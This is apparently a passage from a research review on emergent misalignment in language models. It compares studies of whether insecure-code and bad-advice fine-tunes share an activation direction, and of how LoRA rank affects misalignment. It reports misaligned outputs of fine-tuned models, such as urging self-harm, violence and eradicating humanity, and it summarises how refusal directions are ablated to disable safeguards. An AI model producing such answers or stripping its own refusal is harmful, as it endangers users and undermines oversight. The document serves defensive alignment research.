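For many chat models, one direction is enough to turn off most refusals of harmful requests, even though training covers a wide range of subjects. This shows that a broad behavior can depend on very few directions. But refusal is a safeguard, and removing it doesn't in itself create a low-rank bad behavior. When an edited model answers a harmful request, it uses knowledge and writing ability that it had before the edit, and none of these experiments locates those in a few directions. The edited models' non-refusals also aren't always harmful. In Young's main comparison, a separate classifier judged about 75% of them to be harmful answers.

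Removing the direction may also work by breaking a step that refusal depends on, such as recognizing harm. The addition test is stricter, and refusal passes it in many models. But adding the direction may work by signaling "harmful", which triggers a complete refusal routine that the model already has. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse to a substantial degree before chat training and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them. Training may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency. If so, the fact that one direction can control refusal reflects pretraining as much as later safety training.

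For a defender, removing refusal is the closest parallel to removing misalignment, because both take away something that training added or strengthened. The refusal results are encouraging because subtracting a direction often works and lowers scores on standard benchmarks only slightly. But a system prompt can produce refusal by a second route, a direction estimated from one category of prompts can leave refusal of other categories intact, and removing even five directions has little effect in some larger reasoning models. Subtraction could fail in the same three ways on a misaligned model. Finding out requires experiments on models that fine-tuning has made misaligned, where the direction being tested is for the harmful behavior itself.

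## Testing whether different fine-tunes share a direction: emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on any of several unrelated datasets can make a language model broadly misaligned. If these datasets all produce the same misalignment direction in activation space, a defender could find that direction in one misaligned model and remove it from others, including models whose training data the defender has never seen. If each dataset produces its own direction, the defender has to collect misaligned answers from each new model, and the misbehavior across all the models spans more than one dimension.

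### The original experiment and the datasets that followed

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers never mentioned the code's flaws, such as openings for SQL injection, which lets an attacker run commands on a database. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that, on questions unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. So insecure code doesn't cause the broad misalignment on its own, and what the code implies about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

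Betley and colleagues' main test used eight free-form questions, none about code. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from counting as misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a rate of 20% on the eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

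Turner and colleagues then built three datasets that produce emergent misalignment more strongly: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In each, someone asks for advice and the assistant recommends something harmful in ordinary prose. 14-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Much of the later work on directions uses these datasets, so much of the evidence for a shared direction comes from data with the same format.

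Fine-tunes with similar misalignment rates can also misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items. Some fine-tunes had nearly the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but very different scores on the eight behaviors. Two directions could therefore both lower the overall rate while acting on different kinds of misbehavior.

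### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

The main case for a shared direction comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice using 336 rank-32 LoRA adapters, one for every matrix in every layer, and 18.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. For each of the 48 layers, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned answers. When they added the direction at a single middle layer of the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

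A smaller fine-tune, also trained on medical advice but with only nine rank-1 adapters, gave 11.25% misaligned answers. Removing each layer's own direction brought this to 0%, and removing a single direction brought it to 1%. Removing a direction taken from this small medical model also reduced misaligned answers in a model trained on extreme sports with all 336 adapters, from 20.2% to 4.5%. This is a 78% reduction, even though the two models differed in training data and in the size of the weight update.

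The directions were also similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8 between datasets. This helps explain the transfer, because removing one direction also removes part of any similar direction. If a state points along a second direction whose cosine with the first is c, removing the first reduces the state's component along the second by a fraction c². At a cosine of 0.8, the edit removes 64% of what the second fine-tune added, while at 0.3 it would remove only 9%.

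Two later studies of the same three advice datasets agree. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Nadaf, compared how the three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B released by Turner and colleagues shift the model's activations. After removing a component common to all three, Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the fine-tunes also rely on the same parts of the network. They used Qwen2.5-3B, which has 16 attention units, called heads, in each layer. They copied each head's output, one head at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original toward the misalignment direction at layer 23. Three of the 368 heads ranked among the top five for each of the medical, financial and sports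 models.

They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Substituting one fine-tune's outputs for another's at these heads restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on the likelihood the model assigned to misaligned answers.

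These tests used only nine prompts. More importantly, Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three directions from the same pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, which could make the directions look more alike than they are.

Nadaf's comparison has a different weakness. Random adapters show the effect of an arbitrary weight change, but a fine-tune on good advice would have been a stricter control because it shares the format and tone of the harmful advice. Harmless training can produce shifts much like those from harmful training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that fine-tuning a chat model on secure code moved its activations back toward the base model about as directly as fine-tuning on insecure code did. The removal experiments avoid this problem because they measure behavior, so they are better evidence that the advice fine-tunes share something.

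### Two vectors that cause misalignment but barely overlap

Soligo and colleagues also trained a model with a single rank-1 adapter in one layer and compared the adapter's B vector, the direction it writes to, with the difference-in-means direction at the same layer. Both directions cause misalignment, but their cosine similarity was only 0.04, not far above what random vectors in this space would give. This complicates the account that different fine-tunes share a direction.

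Their first explanation is that both vectors contain a relevant direction along with much that is irrelevant. To test this, they removed the difference-in-means component from B, and misalignment dropped by 30%. The cosine was 0.04, so the removed component was only 4% of B's length.

A simple example shows how such an edit could matter. Let m be the direction that causes misalignment. Suppose the difference in means has a cosine of 0.55 with m, B has a cosine of 0.073 with m, and their remaining components are orthogonal to each other. The cosine between the two vectors is then 0.55 × 0.073 = 0.04. Removing the difference in means from B reduces B's component along m by 0.55², or 30%. If misalignment falls in proportion to that component, the example reproduces both measurements. But in this example, almost all of B's length lies in directions unrelated to misalignment.

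The second explanation is that later layers turn different inputs into the same output. Suppose B and the difference in means are perpendicular vectors b and d of length 1, and a later layer responds to either one by adding w·u, where u is a third perpendicular direction. Steering with b changes the later state by b + wu, and steering with d changes it by d + wu. The cosine between the two changes is

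w² / (1 + w²)

which is zero if w is zero and approaches 1 as w grows. Soligo and colleagues measured the actual changes downstream and found a cosine of up to 0.42, much higher than for random vectors. In the small model, this corresponds to a w of 0.85, so the shared response would be nearly as large as the vectors that set it off.

Both explanations can be true at once. Removing the difference in means from the whole residual stream at that layer cut misalignment by 76%, compared with 30% from editing B alone. Removing it at every layer cut misalignment by 98%. Part of the direction evidently appears only after later computation.

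Searching weights for adapters that write along the known misalignment direction would have missed this one, even though removing that direction from the running model's activations worked. So a low cosine between two fine-tunes doesn't prove that they work differently.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for structure shared across fine-tunes without starting from any one fine-tune's misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and math. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. This gave them 2.1 million features, each with its own direction in activation space.

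They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and is also active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their main comparison, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

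This is broader evidence than the advice results because it includes code. The dictionary came from pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something GPT-4o had already learned. The ranking favored shared features because Wang and colleagues averaged the increases over nine misaligned models, though they report that one model was enough to find the most relevant features.

Even so, GPT-4o's misalignment involves more than one direction. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm rather than toxicity, and the ten directions are more similar to each other than random features are, but not identical. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did cause factual errors. Fine-tuning on each dataset increased the activation of a different mixture of features, and the mixture for insecure code differed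 most from the rest. The models trained on code were also more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on advice more often gave users harmful advice.

Two fine-tunes can share a feature even if their directions are dissimilar, as with the shared core of refusal. If each fine-tune raises a feature of its own by twice as much as the shared one, their directions have a cosine of only 0.2. Removing the shared feature works on both models, but removing the first model's whole direction from the second takes away only a fifth of the shared component. A defender can therefore succeed by removing the shared feature even when removing another model's difference in means would fail.

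### Mostly separate directions in Qwen2.5-32B

The strongest evidence against a single direction comes from *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, by Drake and Eberstadt at Oxford (July 2026). They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B, with rank-32 LoRA in some runs and full fine-tuning in others. They used Betley and colleagues' insecure code and Turner and colleagues' three advice datasets, with secure code and good medical advice as controls. In most conditions, they collected 800 answers to the eight standard questions. They report the share of all answers, including incoherent ones, that are both coherent and misaligned.

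Whether a model became misaligned enough to study depended on the training method. After training on insecure code, the chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning, and within LoRA the rate fell as rank increased. Full fine-tuning on advice produced misaligned answers 21.7% of the time for medical advice, 13.9% for financial and 6.4% for sports. Drake and Eberstadt therefore took the code direction from a LoRA model and the other three from fully fine-tuned models. They computed each direction as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers in the later layers.

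After whitening, the code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Retraining the code model with different random seeds gave directions whose cosines with one another were 0.75 to 0.84, so the choice of dataset changed the direction far more than the random seed did.

Whitening greatly changed the cosine similarity of some pairs. For example, it lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04, so most of their apparent similarity came from a few directions in which activations vary widely anyway. Whitening might also lower the high cosines in the 2025 paper by Soligo and colleagues.

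However, whitening also shrinks similarities that one would expect to be real. The misalignment directions from the base and chat versions of the model had a raw cosine of about 0.80 but a whitened cosine of about 0.31. The whitened cosine between the code and medical advice directions was nearly as high, at 0.27. The small cosines show that the directions are far from identical, but they don't rule out a common component that matters for behavior.

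The difference in training methods could also have affected the results. If it had, the three directions from full fine-tuning should be more similar to each other than to the code direction. Drake and Eberstadt point out that the most similar pair was instead code and medical advice, which came from different methods. The training method is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though four datasets is a small sample.

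They call the result a partially shared subspace. This weakens the claim of a single direction more than the claim of low rank, because four different directions still span at most four dimensions out of 5,120. The difference matters to a defender because a subspace built from known datasets may not contain the direction a new dataset produces.

Nadaf tried to find such a subspace in advance, using only the original chat model. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker. Nadaf did this in four fields, including code, and kept four dimensions for each. The average overlap between fields was 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 by chance. But subspaces built the same way for writing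 style overlapped by 0.801, so overlap between fields isn't specific to personas. Removing the persona subspace from a fine-tuned model as it wrote its answers cut misalignment by 36% (uncertainty range 17% to 52%).

### Transplanting and removing the direction

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether their direction causes misalignment by taking it from one model and adding it to another that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning. Across three training seeds, this produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of equal length. In a larger run with one seed, the misalignment rate was 3.55% with the direction, 0.38% with a sentiment direction and 0.55% with no steering. The misaligned answers were spread across all eight questions.

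The effect is small, and the result excludes a fourth seed because its model gave too few misaligned answers to compute a direction. But the effect is specific, since even a meaningful direction unrelated to misalignment did not produce it. The result shows that a direction can carry over between models with the same pretraining, which is different from carrying over between datasets.

They tested removal on the medical model because it had enough misalignment to reduce. Removing its own direction from the most effective band of layers lowered misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random control stayed near 22%. Coherence was no lower than in the control. Removing the direction from every layer lowered misaligned answers to 3.1% but also reduced coherence somewhat. Removing the code model's direction from the medical model did not reduce its misalignment.

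### Why the transfer results disagree

Soligo and colleagues found that removing a direction learned from one dataset eliminates most of the misalignment caused by another, but Drake and Eberstadt found that it doesn't. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report one such test in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, and it also failed. They compared directions in two models, and in each model some pairs of datasets gave similar directions and others did not. The table lists the main comparisons. Its last column gives the misalignment rate before and after removing the direction learned from the other dataset in the pair.

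| Study | Model | Datasets | Cosine | Rate before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2.5-14B | medical, sports | mostly above 0.8, raw | 20.2% to 4.5% in the sports model |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B | medical, financial | 0.77, raw | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B | medical, insecure code | −0.04, raw | 4.48% to 15.28% in the medical model |
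| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | medical, insecure code | 0.27, whitened | no reduction in the medical model |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | financial, sports | 0.57 raw, 0.04 whitened | not reported |

The disagreement over removal is most likely due to the choice of datasets. The successful transfer was from one kind of advice to another, while both failures were from code to advice. Li and colleagues separated format from content by rewriting the medical advice as programming tasks, and found that format affected the direction more than subject did in Qwen2.5-32B. The direction from medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which has different content but a similar conversational format. Its cosine with the direction from the code version was only 0.46.

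Format also affects behavior. Across the models and datasets that Li and colleagues tested, misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the training data was in code format than when the same content was written as advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a larger set of combinations. Misalignment remained substantial in new subject areas when the task stayed the same, but dropped sharply when the task changed.

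The most surprising result in the table is that removing the code direction raised the medical model's misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, even though that direction was nearly perpendicular to the medical model's own. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, as expected. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal misalignment direction. It does show that removing a direction taken from another model can increase misalignment. But they compare only these three conditions, and without a random direction as a control, it is unclear whether the code direction is special or whether many edits of that size would make this model more misaligned.

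Model size is a weaker explanation. Drake and Eberstadt used Qwen2.5-32B, which is more than twice as large as the model Soligo and colleagues used, but Li and colleagues found high similarity between conversational datasets in Qwen2.5-32B. Size could still affect how well removal transfers, which Li and colleagues did not test between those datasets.

The choice of layers affects how much removing a direction reduces misalignment. Soligo and colleagues got their best results by removing directions throughout the network, and Drake and Eberstadt also found that removing a model's own direction worked better at every layer than in one band of layers. This could explain why one group nearly eliminated misalignment and the other only halved it. It doesn't easily explain why the medical direction worked on the medical model and the code direction failed.

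The misalignment metric probably matters little here, since both groups used the same thresholds for alignment and coherence. Drake and Eberstadt count incoherent answers in the total, which lowers their rates somewhat but would not hide a reduction of 78%.

The similarity metric matters more, but it does not fully resolve the conflict. If format explained everything, the three advice directions would resemble each other more than any of them resembles the code direction. Raw cosines in Li and colleagues' study fit this pattern, but in Drake and Eberstadt's whitened comparison, code and medical advice are the closest pair. The advice datasets may share a style-related component in directions where activations vary widely, and whitening would shrink its contribution.

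Removal acts on the raw activations, so such a component could still help a direction transfer. We then couldn't tell whether removing the transferred direction removes misalignment itself or a style of answering that the misaligned answers depend on. Someone could settle much of this by taking the directions from all four datasets in one model, removing each from all four fine-tunes at the same layers, and reporting the raw and whitened cosines between directions alongside the results.

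### Sharing across model families

A defender might also want to take a direction from one company's model and use it on another's. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. All four were fine-tuned on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. Each model's direction was its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average activation before, on the same 115 prompts.

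Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of bad responses by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions and two other controls fell far short of this reduction in three of the four models, and the result for the fourth, Gemma, depended on which random direction Syed drew. Adding the direction to the original models had little effect. The number of bad responses rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and stayed at 4 in the other three.

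Model families have different activation spaces, so Syed fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's to transfer a direction between them. Six of the twelve transfers reduced the number of bad responses, by 13 to 46 out of 115. But in each of these six, at least one control direction achieved half the reduction or more. The transferred vectors disrupted the behavior, but there is no evidence that they targeted anything the families share.

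These experiments are weaker evidence about misalignment than the title suggests, because they counted a response as "bad" if it contained unrequested code or references to insecure programming. A model can produce these without being malicious. A direction defined as the change from before to after fine-tuning could also largely represent a tendency to write code. Syed did train a control model on secure code, and its direction did not separate the two sets of activations at all. This is surprising, because fine-tuning on secure code moved activations substantially in Drake and Eberstadt's larger model. So far, the evidence that removing a direction taken from another fine-tune reduces misalignment comes from models in the same family, fine-tuned on similar kinds of advice.

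## Varying the rank of the fine-tune

The removal experiments start with a model that is already misaligned. Researchers can also limit the rank of the weight update during training and see whether misalignment still appears. This tests claim (c), that a low-rank update can install the behavior, and may help explain why training on a narrow task makes a model broadly misaligned.

A rank sweep fine-tunes the same model on the same data, changing only the LoRA rank. After each run, the researcher measures narrow skill and broad misalignment separately. Narrow skill is how well the model learned the task in the data, for example its prediction error on held-out insecure code. Broad misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, usually the eight questions from Betley et al.

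If misalignment falls as rank increases while the narrow skill improves, the low-rank updates were probably too limited for the model to learn the task without becoming broadly misaligned. If both rise, misalignment looks more like part of what the training data convey, and the model learns less of it at low ranks. If misalignment peaks at middle ranks, the model could be learning almost nothing at the lowest ranks, a broad shortcut at middle ranks, and the task itself at the highest. A flat curve would suggest that rank doesn't limit the behavior. Without measuring the narrow skill, we couldn't tell whether a model with a low misalignment rate at rank 2 is safe or learned nothing.

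### The smallest updates that work

The simplest case is one rank-1 adapter on one matrix, which can push the residual stream along only a single line. One such adapter, in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B, was trained on bad medical advice and produced 17.5% misaligned answers when scaled to five times its trained strength. Most of the misalignment doesn't appear at the trained strength, so this figure isn't comparable with rates from ordinary fine-tunes, such as the 11.25% from Soligo and colleagues' model with nine rank-1 adapters.

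In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice, and then with rank-32 adapters on all the usual matrices. But they changed the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the adapter's scaling along with the rank, so the two runs don't isolate the effect of rank.

Rao and colleagues also show that other features of the data, such as answer length, can easily mislead. When they retrained the misaligned models on safe answers, the models recovered within 40 examples and seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered models again.

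An adapter can also be confined to one layer but have a higher rank. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for programming, single-layer adapters trained on insecure code caused strong misalignment when placed at layer 21 or 41, less at layer 31 and almost none at layer 51. The effect was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4, and every adapter made the model less coherent.

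Averaging the changes that a single-layer adapter makes to its layer's activations gives a steering vector. Adding such vectors to the original model produced similar misaligned answers, but matching the adapter's level of misalignment required scaling them up so much that the text became less coherent than the adapter's. The vectors therefore captured only part of the effect. This may be because a steering vector, unlike an adapter's change, is the same for every input, or because the adapter uses several directions. The experiment doesn't show which.

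### The sweeps disagree

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, FAR AI, 2025) reports the widest sweep, covering 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with three seeds per rank. Prediction error on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank rose, so the higher ranks learned the task better. As Cundy predicted, misalignment started low, peaked near rank 50 and then declined, but it remained statistically significant at high ranks. The rates were only around 2%, and two of the evaluation questions produced most of the effect.

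In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt used the same insecure code but fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B. The misalignment rate was highest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. In the 7B and 14B versions, it stayed low at every rank.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They trained Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophantic answers. Misalignment rose from rank 4 to rank 16 in all four models, and from rank 16 to rank 128 in all but Mistral.

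| Study | Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | insecure code | around 2%, highest near rank 50 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | insecure code | 10.4%, 7.4%, 5.1% and 1.3% at ranks 1, 8, 32 and 64 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | insecure code | about 2% or less at every rank |
| Nghiem and colleagues | four models of 7 to 9B | code, medical advice, sycophancy | 7%, 23% and 29% at ranks 4, 16 and 128 |

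The rising curve is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because it comes mostly from different data. The pooled rate for Llama at rank 16 was 27%, but when Nghiem and colleagues trained a Llama model on insecure code in their main experiments, only 4.0% of its answers were misaligned. So most of the pooled misalignment probably came from the other two datasets. Low ranks may limit how much a model learns from bad advice, whatever their effect on learning from insecure code. Nghiem and colleagues ran each combination of model, dataset and rank only once, so the rates for single models are rough.

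The other two sweeps are harder to reconcile. They used the same data and models of the same size, but Cundy found the most misalignment near rank 50, where Drake and Eberstadt found that it had fallen most of the way to zero.

The choice of model may matter, since even the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 gave different curves. The prompt format may also matter. Drake and Eberstadt used plain text instead of the model's own chat format, and in one comparison this raised the misalignment rate from 2.1% to 4.8%.

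Noise explains some of the disagreement but probably not all of it. Drake and Eberstadt trained one model per rank in their sweep. The rank 32 model scored 5.1%, but their repeated runs at that rank averaged 3.4%. That gap is nearly as large as the one between ranks 8 and 32, though much smaller than the fall from 10.4% to 1.3%. Cundy's repeated seeds help, but a peak of around 2% on a few questions could easily shift with different questions.

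Both sweeps also have a problem with how they count answers. Models that learn insecure code well often answer ordinary questions in code, which the judge rarely scores as coherent and misaligned, so the measured rate can fall because the model has stopped writing prose. When Drake and Eberstadt counted only coherent prose, misalignment still fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Cundy acknowledges the problem but could not remove it.

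### Learning rate, scaling and quantization

Changing the rank can also change how strongly an adapter acts. In practice, LoRA multiplies the product BA by a factor that depends on the rank k and a constant c:

W′ = W + (c/k)BA

Rank-stabilized LoRA, which Drake and Eberstadt used, replaces the scaling factor c/k with c/√k. With c = 64, the standard factor is 64 at rank 1, 2 at rank 32 and 1 at rank 64, while the rank-stabilized factor is 64, 11.3 and 8 at the same ranks. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) discusses evidence that LoRA's gradients shrink as rank rises, and reports that rank-stabilized scaling or a higher learning rate can correct this. A rank sweep that doesn't adjust for these effects partly compares strong training with weak training.

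Neither Cundy nor Drake and Eberstadt report the learning rate and scaling constant they used at each rank. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 model was their least coherent, with 79% coherent answers compared with 93% at rank 64, as one would expect if its update were too strong. But overly strong updates should also have raised misalignment at Cundy's lowest ranks, and misalignment didn't rise there. Weak training at high ranks doesn't explain the decline Cundy found either, because the prediction error kept falling.

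Cundy's runs at ranks above 192 used weights quantized to 4 bits to save memory, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest of the curve. The peak near rank 50 and the first part of the decline are below rank 192, so quantization doesn't affect them.

The strongest reason to suspect the learning rate comes from experiments that never varied the rank. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained twelve open models on insecure code, all at rank 32. Only two became misaligned with both seeds. In runs where misalignment appeared, the models had on average already learned 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before it became detectable. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

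Because the changes at a fixed rank are this large, a convincing rank sweep would need to tune the learning rate separately for each rank and compare models that are equally skilled at the narrow task. None of the sweeps does this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses a broader set of datasets but trains all its LoRA models at rank 32, so it can't show the effect of rank.

### Does a small update reuse an existing trait?

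Cundy and Drake and Eberstadt give similar explanations for a decline at high ranks. A model already has some representation of a careless or malicious character from its earlier training. Strengthening this character takes only a small change and makes insecure code more likely. Learning exactly when and how to write each security flaw takes a larger change. A small update therefore strengthens the character, which also affects answers unrelated to code, while a large update can teach the model the flaws directly.

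Suppose the data contain ten kinds of flaw, and a rank-1 piece that teaches one kind lowers the training loss by 1. A different piece strengthens the malicious character. It lowers the loss by 0.4 for each kind of flaw that the model hasn't learned directly, and does nothing for the rest. At rank 1, the broad piece is the better choice because it lowers the loss by 4 instead of 1. At rank k, k specific pieces lower the loss by k, while the broad piece plus k − 1 specific ones lower it by

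(k − 1) + 0.4 × (11 − k)

The mixture is better than the specific pieces alone up to rank 8, where it lowers the loss by 8.2 instead of 8. From rank 9, the specific pieces alone are better. The broad piece's contribution also shrinks, from 4 at rank 1 to 1.2 at rank 8, so training would strengthen it less and less. Misalignment would then fall gradually as rank rose, as in Drake and Eberstadt's sweep. Cundy's peak would also require the smallest updates to be too weak to strengthen the character much.

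Drake and Eberstadt tested one part of this explanation by moving the 32B model's activations toward the misalignment direction and measuring the loss on insecure code. The loss fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004, so moving in that direction hardly helped anymore. In the 7B model, the slope was near zero from the start, which fits that model's flat curve. However, the slope for secure code in the original 32B model was −0.37, so most of the benefit is unrelated to security flaws, and the direction may partly represent a tendency to write code.

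The activations give similar evidence. The cosine between the shift from training and the misalignment direction fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and reached −0.10 under full fine-tuning. The change of sign, which Drake and Eberstadt emphasize, is a general effect of full fine-tuning in this model, since full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the misalignment direction by about as much on average. The decline across LoRA ranks is better evidence for their explanation.

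Their evidence that larger updates instead learn the narrow skill is weaker. The measured rate of insecure code was 1.4%, 3.2%, 1.4% and 5.4% at ranks 1, 8, 32 and 64. It was the same at ranks 1 and 32, even though misalignment halved between them. Under full fine-tuning the rate reached 10.8%, but a control model trained on secure code reached 9.7%. The measure barely separates these two models, so it can't show that the first learned to write insecure code instead of becoming misaligned. Cundy's prediction error is a better measure of the narrow skill, but it comes from the sweep with the less certain misalignment curve.

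It is also unclear why a rank-1 LoRA, which has millions of trainable parameters, would be too small for the narrow task. If models became misaligned because they couldn't learn the task directly, misalignment should appear while they are still learning it, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments it appeared after they had learned nearly all of it. The character might still improve the loss slightly after the skill measure levels off, which would explain the timing, but nobody has shown this.

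### Broad misalignment may be the easier solution at any rank

Soligo and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation, that models become broadly misaligned because the broad solution is easier for training to find and keep, even when a narrow one is available.

To compare the narrow and general solutions, they first had to train a model that learned the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. They did this by adding a KL penalty, which discourages changes to the model's predictions during fine-tuning. They found a linear representation of each solution.

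They then compared the two solutions for efficiency and stability. The general solution achieved lower loss on the training data, and random changes to it did less damage. It also had more influence on the model's predictions on text similar to the pretraining data, which suggests that it uses something the model already relies on. Ordinary training favors solutions with these properties, so without something like the KL penalty, it would tend to produce broad misalignment.

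In both explanations, fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned earlier, but they predict different effects from raising the rank. If broad misalignment is a substitute for a skill that doesn't fit in a small update, it should disappear once the rank is high enough. If it is the better solution by the standards of ordinary training, raising the rank alone might not change anything. The narrow solution also has a linear representation, which suggests that low rank isn't what prevents a model from learning it, at least for tasks like harmful advice.

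### Full fine-tuning as a test

Full fine-tuning removes the limit on rank, so it should distinguish between the two predictions. On insecure code, the results for Qwen2.5-32B fit the idea of a substitute. The misalignment rate was near zero, and changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data never raised it above 1.6% of coherent prose answers. The rate also stayed below 1% in checkpoints taken during training, so the model didn't become misaligned early and then recover.

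Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether full fine-tuning avoided misalignment only because its updates were large. They penalized the size of the weight change, and misalignment stayed at or below 1.1%. But the stronger penalties also reduced insecure code to zero, so those models hadn't learned the task and provide little evidence about how they would have learned it. With the weakest penalty, the model scored 1.1% on insecure code, close to the rank-1 LoRA's 1.4%, but only 0.75% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 10.4% of the LoRA's. This suggests that the limit on rank matters more than the size of the update, though the comparison is based on one run of each model.

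Bad medical advice gave the opposite result. After full fine-tuning on it, roughly 22% of the 32B model's answers were misaligned, as were 24% of the 7B model's, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues found rates of 17% to 37% after full fine-tuning four other models on risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on the misinformation, the rate rose from 12–18% with rank-16 LoRA to 28–34% with full fine-tuning. These results fit Soligo and colleagues' explanation better, because the limited capacity of a low-rank update can't explain misalignment when training could change every weight.

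Drake and Eberstadt propose two routes to misalignment. When the training task is far from broad misalignment in the model's representations, as they think insecure code is, only a low-rank update produces misalignment, as a shortcut to learning the task. When the task is close, as with medical advice, learning it leads to misalignment at any rank. They ruled out the simplest alternative, that more openly harmful data cause more misalignment. Extreme sports advice had the highest harm rating of their four datasets but produced far less misalignment than medical advice.

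The weak point is their direct measure of this distance, which barely separated medical advice from code. Li and colleagues provide some independent support with a different kind of distance. In six models, they measured how far the original model's activations on each of 822 test prompts were from its average activation on the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Code-format datasets were also farther from the test prompts than advice datasets were. But Li and colleagues did not vary the LoRA rank, so their result supports the role of distance without showing that it interacts with rank.

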